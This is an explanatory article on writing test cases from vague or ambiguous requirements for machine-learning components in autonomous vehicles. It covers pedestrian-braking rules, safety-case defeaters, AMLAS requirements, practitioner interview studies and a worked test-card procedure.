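# Writing test cases from ambiguous requirements for autonomous systems that use machine learning

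## What a test case needs from a requirement

A requirement states what a system or one of its components must do, under which conditions, and how well. A test case makes the requirement checkable by specifying a situation, the expected result, and a rule for deciding whether the observed result passes or fails. Requirements for autonomous systems such as driverless cars and drones are often too broad to test directly ("detect pedestrians", "yield to traffic", "stay within scope"). Someone has to turn them into specific test cases, and doing so can expose faults that people missed when they only read the requirement.

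Before testing the requirement "the vehicle shall detect pedestrians", a tester needs to know who counts as a pedestrian. A worked example in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) shows that the dictionary is little help. Merriam-Webster's "a person going on foot" leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. If the requirement says "person" instead, its definition leads to "human", and so on, without reaching a word that needs no further definition.

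The tester also needs to know the pedestrian's situation. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) propose that a specification should list the pedestrian's pose, movement and activity, as well as anything that makes a person hard to see, such as poor light, clothing, crowds, or an object in the way. They also want a detection range for each driving scenario, with limits on timing and uncertainty.

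Whether a detection is useful depends on distance and time. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared (a hard stop on a dry road), it travels about 7 metres before it starts to slow and another 12 before it stops, 19 in total. A system that detects every stationary pedestrian at 15 metres would therefore satisfy the requirement as written, but the car would still hit them all at nearly 30 km/h.

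The requirement also omits how often the system must detect pedestrians. A tester therefore can't tell whether one miss in a thousand approaches fails the car, or whether a pedestrian seen in one video frame and lost in the next counts as detected. Developers can specify this with numbers. For example, the requirements in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), for a pedestrian-braking system that runs in simulation, include a maximum miss rate of 7% within 50 metres.

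The test oracle is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour is correct. It may be a label, a formula, a reference driver or a human judge. A person at the trackside can judge whether a car meets the requirement "the car must not touch the mannequin". For "the camera system must detect the mannequin", people have to mark where the mannequin stands in each image and decide how far off the system's answer may be. The detector is typically a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. This makes the tester's job harder, because the code contains no definition of "pedestrian" for her to look up. She also has to know the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, objects) in which the designers mean the system to work. For example, failing to detect the mannequin in a snowstorm counts against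 the car only if its makers claimed that it works in snow.

The US pedestrian-braking standard, FMVSS 127, shows the details a test case needs from a requirement and how people dispute them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, adopted it in May 2024. It requires new light vehicles to brake by themselves when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, at any forward speed above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h. A separate clause sets track tests in which the car must not touch a pedestrian mannequin.

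NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) is the agency's reply to carmakers' petitions for changes to the standard. Much of it concerns details that a tester has to fill in when a requirement omits them. The carmakers asked NHTSA to tolerate contact at up to 10 km/h and to pass a car that succeeds on only some of its runs, such as five out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests and kept the requirement of no contact on any run. If the runs are independent, a car that avoids the mannequin 95% of the time has a 99.6% chance of avoiding it on at least five of seven runs, but only a 70% chance of avoiding it on all seven. Most makers have until September 2029 to comply, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give them until September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency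 Braking Deadline* (2026).

### Ambiguous, vague, incomplete, wrong

A requirement defect is a fault in the requirement itself, as opposed to a fault in the system or in the test.

An ambiguous requirement has two or more definite readings. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, borrow an example in which a water tank's pumps must shut off if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". Because the level varies constantly, this could refer to the mean, median, root mean square or minimum over the past four seconds. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. If waves swing the level evenly between 98 and 106 metres every two seconds, the mean and median are 102 metres and the root mean square is slightly higher, so the pumps stop under any of those readings. The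 minimum is 98 metres, so under the engineers' reading the pumps keep running even though the level repeatedly reaches 106 metres.

A tester who tries only still water at 101 metres gets the same verdict under all four readings, so she doesn't discover the ambiguity. A grammar check wouldn't have helped her much either. Kamsties and colleagues report that one requirements document contained 4 ambiguities of language and 54 that only a reader who knew the application or the other requirements could have spotted.

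A requirement is vague when a word in it, such as "close" or "safe", has no definite boundary. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, complained that "imminent" in FMVSS 127 had this fault. NHTSA declined to define the word and said its plain meaning was enough. But it deleted the word from the track test for braking behind another vehicle, because that test checks for contact, regardless of when the brakes come on. (The pedestrian test never contained the word.) "Imminent" remains in the general requirement to install the equipment, and that requirement has no performance test.

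A tester can often resolve an ambiguous requirement by asking whoever wrote it which reading they meant. If the requirement is vague, the writer may never have had a specific number in mind, so someone has to choose one and justify it.

An incomplete requirement leaves out a case or condition that matters. "Detect pedestrians in daylight" omits darkness, while FMVSS 127 covers both, according to the summary in National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A requirement can also lack a way to check whether it has been met. FMVSS 127 requires a car to light a warning lamp when it detects a malfunction in the braking system. Carmakers asked for a test procedure, but NHTSA refused in 2024. The November 2026 proposal includes procedures for checking that a system detects a malfunction and alerts the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two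 Years*.

A requirement can be definite and still demand something other than what its author wanted. Defining a pedestrian as "a person going on foot" excludes wheelchair users, and according to a footnote in the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a specification that excludes them is arguably invalid and not only ambiguous. A tester could write many test cases from it without ever including a wheelchair user. A requirement can also be stricter than intended. NHTSA found this in its own standard's test with an obstructed pedestrian, for very narrow vehicles at the extreme of the permitted tolerances, and amended the text.

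Requirements can also be inconsistent with one another or infeasible. Carmakers in effect claimed that the no-contact rule was infeasible when they called it impracticable. NHTSA answered that one car not designed for the standard could already meet most of its requirements.

### Safety cases and defeaters

These faults matter most where somebody relies on the requirements to argue that a system is safe. Developers in defence and other hazardous fields do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A claim asserts something about the system. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) gives the example "The train is safe". Evidence is the facts that bear directly on a claim, such as the results in a test report, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.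 No single document could settle whether the train is safe, so the developers break that claim into smaller and smaller claims until a test or an inspection can support or refute each one.

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt some part of this structure. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) classifies defeaters by what they attack. Suppose the claim is that a car detects pedestrians at night, and the evidence is a log of 500 successful test drives. A video of the car missing a pedestrian at night would be a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the claim is false. Finding that half of the drives took place at dusk would be an undermining defeater, because it discredits the evidence. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. For example, if all 500 drives were on lit streets, the car could have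 passed them all and still be unable to detect pedestrians on an unlit road.

Engineers have always had doubts about their safety cases, but they often left those doubts out of the document. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) made a systematic search for such doubts, called defeaters, part of the method. Bloomfield and Rushby had seen older kinds of safety case struggle with autonomous systems that relied on machine learning.

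### The Adelard argument

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) treat a missing test case as evidence about the requirement. They wrote their report at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, for Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's science and technology laboratory. It contains templates, which are outlines of safety arguments that developers can adapt to their own system. They had in mind a surveillance drone and an autonomous vehicle that carries equipment over fairly well-managed ground.

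The template for requirements starts from the claim that a system is acceptably safe if it satisfies its requirements. This can hold only if the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Well-defined requirements should be unambiguous, consistent, feasible and verifiable, among other things. A complete set covers every applicable safety issue. A valid set reduces risk to a level that is tolerable and as low as is reasonably practicable. As the wheelchair example shows, a requirement can be clear and testable and still leave people in danger, which is why the template treats these properties separately.

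Bloomfield and colleagues expect trouble with the first of these properties. In tasks such as object recognition, the range of possible inputs is so large that engineers can hardly describe it formally. At the level of the whole system, they use informal phrases, such as the report's example "always yield to traffic on the left". A tester would want to know whether a parked van or a cyclist on the pavement counts as traffic, and what the car should do when the driver on the left has stopped and is waving it through.

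The defeater is therefore that it may be difficult to derive test cases from the requirements. This counts against the claim that the requirements are well-defined, because testability is a standard criterion for a good requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues add that it may also count against their validity, because if a requirement fails to capture the risky situation, the developers' view of what risk is tolerable may be flawed too. For example, a team that cannot describe a test with a half-hidden child also has no miss rate for half-hidden children, so its estimate of the overall risk includes a guess about them.

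Bloomfield and colleagues recommend combining additional testing with improved requirements. Testers may find it "impossible to express test cases well", in their words, because they cannot state what they are testing or what result they expect. Either problem can prompt the requirement's author to make it more specific. In the junction example, the parked van is a case where the requirement's conditions are incomplete, because nobody has settled which road users the rule covers. With the waving driver, the situation is clear, but the requirement doesn't settle how the system should respond.

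Difficulty writing test cases is a good reason to check the requirement, but only weak evidence that it is defective. A tester can get stuck on a sound requirement because her simulator renders rain badly or because she does not understand the sensor. The report's summary table describes the defeater more narrowly than the discussion does, as a difficulty that arises "when using simulation for testing". The remedies in the table include reviewing the test cases, writing more of them, testing at several levels from single modules to field trials, and revising requirements as development proceeds. Being able to write test cases easily does not show that a requirement is sound either. Test cases come easily from the water-tank sentence and from "a person going on foot", and both are defective.

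The argument is based on expert opinion. Adelard held two workshops, one in June 2020 on requirements and one in July 2020 on sensors and the monitors that check them. Its staff and outside experts, including people from the Ministry of Defence, Dstl, the United States and Germany, brainstormed defeaters, which are reasons why the safety arguments might fail. Bloomfield and colleagues take some reassurance from finding that every defeater on requirements already had a place in the overall case. That reassurance is mild at best, since the participants had been looking at parts of the templates. Difficulty in deriving test cases is on the list because experts thought of it, and the list doesn't show how often it occurs or how often it leads anyone to a faulty requirement. The team had not yet tried the templates on a specific vehicle, which was its next step.

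Bloomfield and colleagues also caution that more tests and better wording may reduce a defeater's effect without removing it, or may change the safety case because the developers now claim less. Suppose a team rewrites "shall detect pedestrians" as "shall detect standing adults, at least half visible, within 40 metres in daylight". Test cases are now easy to draft, but the requirement no longer covers children or darkness. Bloomfield and colleagues want the team to explain such limits to whoever accepts the risk and to pass them on to users, for instance through training.

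Someone should also record why the remaining doubt seemed acceptable. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a record with fields for the reasons a defeater was included or dismissed and for the underlying assumptions, so that reviewers can reopen the question when circumstances change. Some doubts will concern circumstances the developer does not control, such as pedestrians learning that driverless cars stop for everyone and starting to step out in front of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) classes these as contextual doubt, and one suggested way to manage them is to keep monitoring the safety case while the system is in use.

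## Why requirements on learned systems are hard to test

Careless wording often makes a requirement such as "the vehicle shall detect pedestrians" hard to test. When a learned component does the detecting, careful wording solves only part of the problem, because nobody wrote down the criteria the component uses to identify pedestrians.

### Data in place of a rule

Engineers can program a car to brake when the gap ahead falls below a certain distance, but nobody has managed to write down what a pedestrian looks like in terms a computer can check. So developers collect images, pay people to mark the pedestrians in them, and train a model to reproduce the marks. What counts as a pedestrian for the finished component depends on which images the developers collected and how the labellers marked them.

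Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) observe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that people in machine learning often treat requirements as implicit in the data. AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages, from setting the scope to deployment, and calls for 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

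Letting the data define the requirement appeals to developers because they don't have to specify what they want. But the data contain few examples of rare events such as accidents, and developers still need a concrete requirement to test against to show that the system controls the risk.

Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that the AI company DeepMind built to detect acute kidney failure. In its training data, 93.6% of the patients were male, and no requirement on the balance of the data ruled out a model that worked mainly for men. A tester who drew test patients from the same records might not notice that a model worked poorly for women. If such a model were right about 95% of the men and only 70% of the women, it would still be right about 93.4% of patients overall.

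Labels are also an unstable specification. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey of the research, describe "pedestrian" as an inherently unspecifiable concept. They cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average were only 81% consistent with their own earlier labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a model that reads images of the retina. Its error rate fell by 30% when researchers replaced labels settled by a majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication. If the labels are the closest thing to a specification, changing how the specialists settled their disagreements changed the specification.

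### Words and pixels

Requirements describe people, lanes and distances, but a camera-based component receives a grid of numbers. In one AMLAS example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. Hawkins and colleagues translate this into criteria a tester can measure in an image, such as locating pedestrians within 5 pixels of their true position.

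One example requirement in AMLAS allows an error of 5 pixels, but the distance this represents on the road depends on the camera and the direction of the error. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, with 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view, 5 pixels sideways is about 26 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. But if the system judges distance by how far below the horizon a person's feet appear, an error of up to 5 pixels could place a person who is 50 metres away anywhere between 43 and 61 metres away. The component could meet the requirement and still place someone who is on the crossing ten metres beyond it. Another AMLAS example requires positions to be within 50 centimetres of the truth. To meet that limit for distance at 50 metres, this camera would have to locate the feet to within about 0.3 pixels.

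It is also hard to translate results about pixels back into requirements written in words. Researchers can prove that a network gives the same answer for a particular image as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this is of little help to a user who wants to know how well the network works in rain. Rain changes some pixels a great deal and others hardly at all, so the proof doesn't cover it.

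They call the difference between what people intend and the written requirements a "semantic gap", and trace it to a component taking over perception and decisions from an accountable human. A human driver knows without being told that a man carrying a mattress is still a pedestrian, but a component may not.

### Why one failure settles little

If a sorting program returns an unsorted list even once, the program is wrong. Learned components make some mistakes even when they work well, so developers set a required success rate. One AMLAS example requires the component to identify any person present in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Suppose a tester shows it ten people, and each detection is independent of the others. A component that finds exactly 93% of people will find all ten about 48% of the time, and one that finds only 80% will still do so 11% of the time. Neither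 one miss nor ten successes is therefore enough to tell whether the component meets the requirement.

Two testers could also score the same component differently. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are correct. If people appear in only 5% of the images, a component that always reports an empty area is 95% accurate and passes. But the requirement could mean that the component must find 93% of the people present, and by that measure the same component scores zero.

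A rate also gives every mistake the same weight. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30, and missing a pedestrian in the car's path is worse than missing one on the pavement. Shahbeigi and Hawkins therefore warn that recall (the share of real pedestrians that the component finds) can be high even when the system is not operating safely.

Some single failures matter. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, distinguish isolated errors, which a system may tolerate, from systematic ones that a particular input triggers every time. Suppose the shadow of a certain bridge always hides the lane marking from the detector. A low average failure rate doesn't protect the car there, because the detector fails every time the car reaches the bridge in sunshine. In their view, any failure that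 testers can reproduce invalidates the assumptions behind that rate, and the developers must repeat the safety process.

### What gets lost between levels

Different teams build the car's parts, train its models and label its data, so developers divide a requirement on the car into separate requirements for each. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to justify each division, and the AMLAS crossing example shows why. The car-level requirement is that the component must identify pedestrians near the crossing in their correct position from 50 metres. The model-level requirement is that every bounding box (the rectangle the component draws around a pedestrian) must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

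A component that draws no boxes literally satisfies the rule about boxes, and so does one that draws a tiny box around each pedestrian's shoe. Hawkins and colleagues offer the rule only as an illustration, and their further requirements on position and accuracy partly address this problem. But none of their example requirements on the model includes the 50 metres.

The data need requirements as well. If the model must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres, somebody has to tell the labellers which part of a person to measure from. The AMLAS example uses the part of the body closest to the roadway, which for someone hailing a taxi is the fingertips. A tester who measured from the middle of the body could fail a component that had learned its labels perfectly, because the fingertips of an outstretched arm are at least 50 centimetres away from that point.

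AMLAS tells developers to write and justify such requirements, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins acknowledge that it gives no detailed guidance on how to structure, assess or trace them back to the car. (Hawkins is an author of both documents.) Shahbeigi and colleagues try to supply this guidance in their case study of a simpler task, keeping a car in its lane on a US highway. The car travels at a constant 31 metres per second and never overtakes. A learned component finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and a controller steers.

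The paper rejects the conventional requirement that, when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their detected positions to the tracker, because a detector that outputs the wrong positions would comply. Its own format adds a context, a metric, a threshold, the number of images over which to judge the detector, a permitted probability of failure, and a confidence level.

| Level | What must hold |
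|---|---|
| Car | It stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below one in 100 million per hour |
| Perception | The error in the car's sideways position does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames |
| Learned model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995 |
| Learned model | The average mean squared error of correctly detected markings is below 0.66 m |

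Shahbeigi and colleagues limit gaps in detection to 0.94 seconds in one place and 94 frames in another, which implies 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, and the car covers 44 metres in that time. An accuracy of 0.889 allows about 40,000 wrong frames an hour, but the car is allowed to leave its lane only once in 100 million hours. It can meet that limit only if wrong frames rarely come in long runs, which accuracy doesn't measure. A tester who shuffles the images, as people commonly do when they evaluate a model, can't measure these runs either.

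The limit of 0.66 metres also changes meaning between the perception requirement and the model requirement. For perception, it is a maximum that the error may exceed only briefly. For the model, it is an average of squared errors, which should be in square metres. A detector that placed both lane markings 0.8 metres too far to the left in every frame would have a mean squared error of 0.64. It would pass the model requirement if its markings still counted as detections, but the car would break the perception requirement within two seconds. Taking the square root of the average would catch this detector, but not one that was 0.8 metres off for two seconds of a twenty-second test and exact for the rest, which would also break the perception requirement.

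Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that accuracy should be at least 0.973, assuming that errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. They then set the threshold at 0.889, which allows four times as many errors, and explain this in one sentence by citing other safeguards in the system and validation results. They leave the full derivations to later work. The 0.889 threshold doesn't affect whether a model passes, because any model that meets the thresholds for recall and precision has an accuracy of at least 0.90.

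Readers can find these problems only because the York team published every level of its requirements with the numbers, which few developers do. The case study reports no test results for a trained model, so it shows that it is possible to write a traceable chain of requirements, but not yet that the chain makes a car safe.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking such a chain by expert review or simulation. For the simulation, developers build a system that meets the component's requirements and see whether the car behaves safely. It makes sense to simulate the worst component the requirements allow. In the lane example, a tester would shift every marking sent to the tracker by 0.8 metres and watch where the car goes. She could do this before anyone has trained a model.

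### What engineers report

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people from five companies about these problems for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. The seven group interviews, held between December 2021 and April 2022, included product owners, system architects, data scientists, a test engineer and a safety engineer. The researchers showed them a diagram of the path from data collection to the finished driving function, asked how requirements at one end relate to those at the other, and sorted the answers by theme.

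About 90% of the participants talked about breaking requirements down. One could work out from the function's requirements roughly how accurate the system had to be, but not how precisely the labellers had to work. That depended on software that other people were writing, and the participant said that things easily got lost with "so many translations on the way".

Participants also found it hard to say in advance which classes of object the data should distinguish. A team may not know whether it will later need to tell cyclists from people pushing bicycles, and relabelling a large dataset is expensive. One participant dealt with this by specifying many classes in case they were needed later. Another said that teams have to work out requirements for outside labelling suppliers through trial and error.

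Participants also struggled to put quality into numbers. One asked whether 100% recall with 50% precision would be good enough, which would mean a detector that finds every pedestrian but is wrong half the times it reports one. A car that braked for every report would be unpleasant for its passengers and dangerous for the drivers behind it. The participants could not disclose their actual targets for confidentiality reasons, so the study does not show which numbers they choose.

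Two interviewees described clients who set requirements that nobody could meet. One client had clearly specified how accurate the labels should be, but the labelling company found that the client's own data made that accuracy impossible. The same problem could arise with the camera described above, in which a pedestrian 200 metres away is about 8 pixels tall. A requirement to mark people to within 2% of their height would mean marking that pedestrian to within a sixth of a pixel, and a reviewer who read only the requirement wouldn't notice the problem.

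One participant expected to start with a rough set of requirements and discover through real-world testing "exactly how we want to behave". This supports the idea that tests can improve a requirement, but a team that decides what it wants by watching what the car does can end up writing requirements that the car already meets.

Habibullah and colleagues recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts. Three of the nine authors worked for companies in the field. The study's percentages give the share of participants who raised a topic and don't measure how often a problem occurs or what harm it does.

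In *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) report broadly similar findings from 19 later interviews about labellers' instructions, held at six companies and four research organisations. Ambiguity and poor coverage of unusual cases each came up in more than 15 interviews. One such case is whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Labellers also differ in how they interpret an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object. If a parked car hides a woman's legs but not her feet, one labeller might draw a box around her that stops at the car's roof, and another might add a second box around her feet.

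Saeeda and colleagues also show that some of the difficulty comes from limited time and money rather than the nature of the task. Labellers skip unusual cases to meet quotas, and one interviewee described a cut in manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. Another interviewee thought that unambiguous instructions were impossible because the images themselves are ambiguous, a problem that more money would not solve.

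Requirements also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. Their paper, *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, describes developers who retrain models and add abilities faster than anyone updates the requirements documents. Suppose a team extends a pedestrian detector to predict where each person will be in two seconds. If the requirement still covers only where people are now, the tester has no expected result or pass mark for the predictions. The interviewees' remarks are clear evidence that systems change fast, but the growing backlog of outdated requirements is more Saeeda and Abraham's interpretation, since many of the quotations don't mention requirements.

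The three studies are not fully independent. All come from researchers around Gothenburg, and two people who worked on the 2023 study also worked on *RE for AI in Practice*. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) appears to draw on the same interviewees as *RE for AI in Practice*, so it adds no separate confirmation. Together, they are good evidence that engineers run into these problems, at least in one well-connected part of the European car industry.

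### How much anyone can specify

Researchers disagree about what to do when a requirement cannot be written in full, and one option is to accept the data as the specification. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, Aravantinos and Diehl proposed in 2018 to replace conventional low-level requirements with the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings, together with a description of the domain that the data should cover. The reasoning is that these determine what the component does, and any written requirement about pedestrians would only approximate them.

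A tester who accepts this spends much of her time on the data. She checks who chose the images, what the labelling instructions were and which cases are missing, and then tests the component on labelled images that it hasn't seen. But the training and test data usually share their faults. If neither set contains a wheelchair user, the component can get a perfect score without ever having processed an image of one. Such a test shows whether the model learned what was in the data. To check whether the data contained what people wanted, she needs expected results from another source.

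Salay and Czarnecki, whose work Shahbeigi and Hawkins also summarise, recommend partial specifications. Nobody can list everything that makes something a pedestrian, but people can state some conditions a correct answer must satisfy. For example, a pedestrian in plain view can't vanish for one video frame and reappear in the next, and nobody walks at 60 km/h. A developer could also describe the human body as a jointed wireframe and use it to rule out impossible shapes.

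These conditions suit testing because a tester can check many of them without labels (the section on describing situations covers how to generate tests from them). A component that breaks a condition that really is necessary has a fault, but the tester learns much less if it satisfies them all, since a component that steadily tracks a lamppost as a pedestrian would break neither of the two conditions above. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification viable but admit that it is hard to say when a partial specification is sufficient. They would also monitor the system while it runs, to catch some of what the specification leaves out.

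A more optimistic view is that full requirements become possible once the domain is narrow enough. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) accept part of this in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*. They write that on a motorway, designers know the typical conditions and objects, and how those objects typically behave. Shahbeigi and colleagues similarly write requirements for one narrow set of conditions, such as a sunny day, then add others, such as rain, until the requirements cover the whole operational design domain.

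This gives a tester a list to work through, but the list grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. She also has to test whether the car notices when it leaves the domain, since the requirements don't cover what it should do there. The list may also be incomplete. Marko and colleagues point out that cyclists and pedestrians sometimes turn up on motorways, where the law forbids them, and that designers can easily overlook such cases. They conclude that nobody can define an operational design domain completely, because anything physically possible can happen.

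The optimistic view is most convincing when the component's inputs are simple as well. One AMLAS example is a neural network that gives drones steering advice to prevent collisions. Its inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could state precisely that the network must not give inconsistent alerts and check this with a mathematical solver. By contrast, a camera delivers millions of pixels even on an empty, sunny motorway. Narrowing the domain reduces the number of situations a tester has to cover, but it doesn't define which patterns of pixels represent a person, so she still has to rely on labels and partial conditions for that.

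## Drafting test cases step by step, and what each blank reveals

A tester can find out how much of a particular requirement she can test, even when nobody can specify the learned component completely. In the procedure below, she writes down everything a test needs and sees where she had to guess. It takes two people and some paper, so a team can do it before the system exists.

### The procedure

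The tester starts by copying the requirement word for word. A paraphrase could preserve only one of the requirement's possible meanings without anyone noticing, because people tend to settle on the first meaning that occurs to them, as the engineers with the water tank did.

Next, she marks every term she would have to interpret. A term needs a mark if two reasonable people could disagree about whether it applies in a particular case. In "the vehicle shall detect pedestrians", she would mark "detect" and "pedestrians".

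She then fills in a test card for one situation. The card has eight fields, shown here with entries she might write for the pedestrian requirement.

| Field | What the tester writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | What must be true before the test starts | Dry road, daylight, car at a steady speed |
| Range of each variable | What changes between runs, and how far | Car at 20 to 50 km/h, pedestrian 1.1 to 1.9 m tall |
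| Stimulus | The event that should trigger the behaviour | A pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 m ahead |
| Expected result | What the system must do | It reports a pedestrian |
| Tolerance | How far off the result may be | Position within 1 m |
| Time limit | How soon, and for how long | Within 0.3 s, then in every frame |
| Pass mark | How many runs must succeed, out of how many | 99 of 100 |
| Source of truth | The test oracle, and the record it works from | The measured position of a mannequin |

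She also marks every entry she had to make up. Here, the expected result and the word "pedestrian" come from the requirement, and she guessed the rest. If she has no basis even for a guess, she leaves the field blank.

A second person then fills in the same card from the same sentence, without seeing the first card or talking to the tester. *Measuring Requirements Ambiguity* (2014), a chapter of *Exploring Requirements Two*, describes a similar technique called an ambiguity poll. A manufacturer was considering an automated system for handling catalogue enquiries, and 14 qualified people independently estimated what it would cost. Their estimates ran from $15,000 to $3 million, so the company's president halted the feasibility study to wait for a clearer requirement. Some of that spread may have come from disagreement about prices rather than about what to build. Test cards avoid this because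 both people write down what the system must do.

Even if the two cards match, the requirement may still be ambiguous. If 90% of readers take a sentence one way and 10% take it another, two readers picked at random will disagree only 18% of the time, and a group of five will include a disagreement only 41% of the time. It helps to choose a second person who is likely to read the sentence differently, such as a driver or a maintenance engineer rather than another tester from the same team.

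Finally, the two people compare their cards field by field and send their questions to whoever has the authority to change the requirement.

### What each kind of trouble suggests

| Trouble with the card | Likely defect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither person can fill in a field | Incomplete | The owner supplies the missing condition, limit or response |
| The two people make different entries | Ambiguous | The owner chooses one reading and writes down an example that rules out the other |
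| They agree on the meaning but not on where the boundary lies | Vague | The owner chooses a boundary and records the reason for it |
| Nobody can stage the situation or label the result | Unverifiable | The owner replaces it with something a tester can observe, or narrows the requirement |
| Two requirements demand opposite results in the same situation | Inconsistent | The owner decides which one takes priority, or limits each to different conditions |

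These are only likely defects, so it's worth asking an engineer about a blank before bothering the owner.

An ambiguous requirement can also be hard to tell from a vague one. If one person writes "stop" and the other writes "slow down", they have probably read the requirement differently. If they write "within 3 metres" and "within 5 metres", they probably agree about what "close" means, but each had to invent a number.

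Two cards can also match when the requirement is wrong, as with "a person going on foot". The cards help catch this error only if the owner reads them and notices that they describe something she didn't want.

### A constructed example: yielding to the left

The phrase "always yield to traffic on the left" comes from Bloomfield and colleagues, but the rest of this example is fictional. A driverless cart carries supplies around a depot in Maine, where traffic keeps to the right. It is 3 metres long, travels at up to 5 metres per second (18 km/h), and shares roads 6 metres wide with vans, forklifts, bicycles and other carts. Part of its route is on public roads.

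Two testers, Ann and Ben, mark "always", "yield", "traffic" and "on the left". They then fill in their cards separately.

| Field | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The cart approaches a crossroads without signs | The cart is moving, anywhere on its route |
| Range of each variable | Van at 10 to 30 km/h, due up to 5 s before or after the cart | Van, forklift, bicycle or pedestrian at any speed |
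| Stimulus | A van approaches on the road to the cart's left | Anyone moving comes within 20 m on the cart's left side |
| Expected result | The cart stops and waits until the van has passed | The cart doesn't make the other road user brake or swerve |
| Tolerance | Up to 0.5 m past the line | Braking of up to 2 m/s² is acceptable |
| Time limit | (blank) | (blank) |
| Pass mark | (blank) | (blank) |
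| Source of truth | Video of the line | Speed and steering log from the other vehicle |

Ann and Ben reach different verdicts because they read "yield" differently. Suppose the cart enters the crossroads 4 seconds before a van is due from the left. The cart takes 1.8 seconds to travel the 9 metres needed to get its whole length across, so the van's driver doesn't need to brake. Ann fails the cart because it didn't stop, and Ben passes it.

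They also disagree about "on the left". Ann means the road that joins from the left, and Ben means anywhere to the left of the cart. Where traffic keeps right, every oncoming vehicle passes on the left. A developer who combined Ann's reading of "yield" with Ben's reading of "on the left" would build a cart that stops for every oncoming van.

Both testers left the time limit blank because they did not know how long the cart may wait. If four carts reach a crossroads at once from four directions, each has another on its left, so under Ann's reading all four wait forever without violating the requirement.

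Ben's source of truth doesn't work for pedestrians because they have no speed logs. Even a van's log doesn't show whether the driver braked for the cart or for a pothole.

On public roads, a second requirement applies: the cart must go ahead whenever the law gives it priority. Under the Maine Legislature's *Right-of-way*, a driver at an ordinary public intersection has priority over a vehicle on the left and must yield to one on the right. At a roundabout, the driver yields to the left. So if a van is on the cart's left at an ordinary intersection, the cart would have to wait under the first requirement and go under the second.

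Human drivers have trouble with this too. DriveSmartBC's *Roundabout or Uncontrolled Intersection?* describes a driver in British Columbia who yielded to traffic from her left, entered a traffic circle, and collided with a car from her right. The circle had no yield signs at the time, so the law required drivers to yield to traffic from the right.

Ann and Ben send the owner questions that describe situations instead of asking what a word means, because an owner asked to define "yield" may reply with another word that needs defining.

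| Question | Owner's answer | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| The cart will be clear of the crossroads 2 seconds before a van arrives from the left. May it go first? | Yes | Ambiguous ("yield") |
| A van overtakes the cart on a straight road. Does the rule apply? | No, it applies only at junctions | Ambiguous ("on the left") |
| Does the rule cover cyclists, pedestrians and parked vans? | It covers cyclists but not parked vans. Pedestrians have their own requirement | Vague ("traffic") |
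| Four carts arrive at once. Which goes first? | I hadn't thought of that. The control room should decide | Incomplete |
| A guard waves the cart through while a van waits on its left. Does it go? | Yes | Wrong ("always") |
| On a public road, does the cart wait for a van on its left? | It follows Maine law | Inconsistent |
| How do we know why the van's driver braked? | Measure the gap in time instead | Unverifiable |
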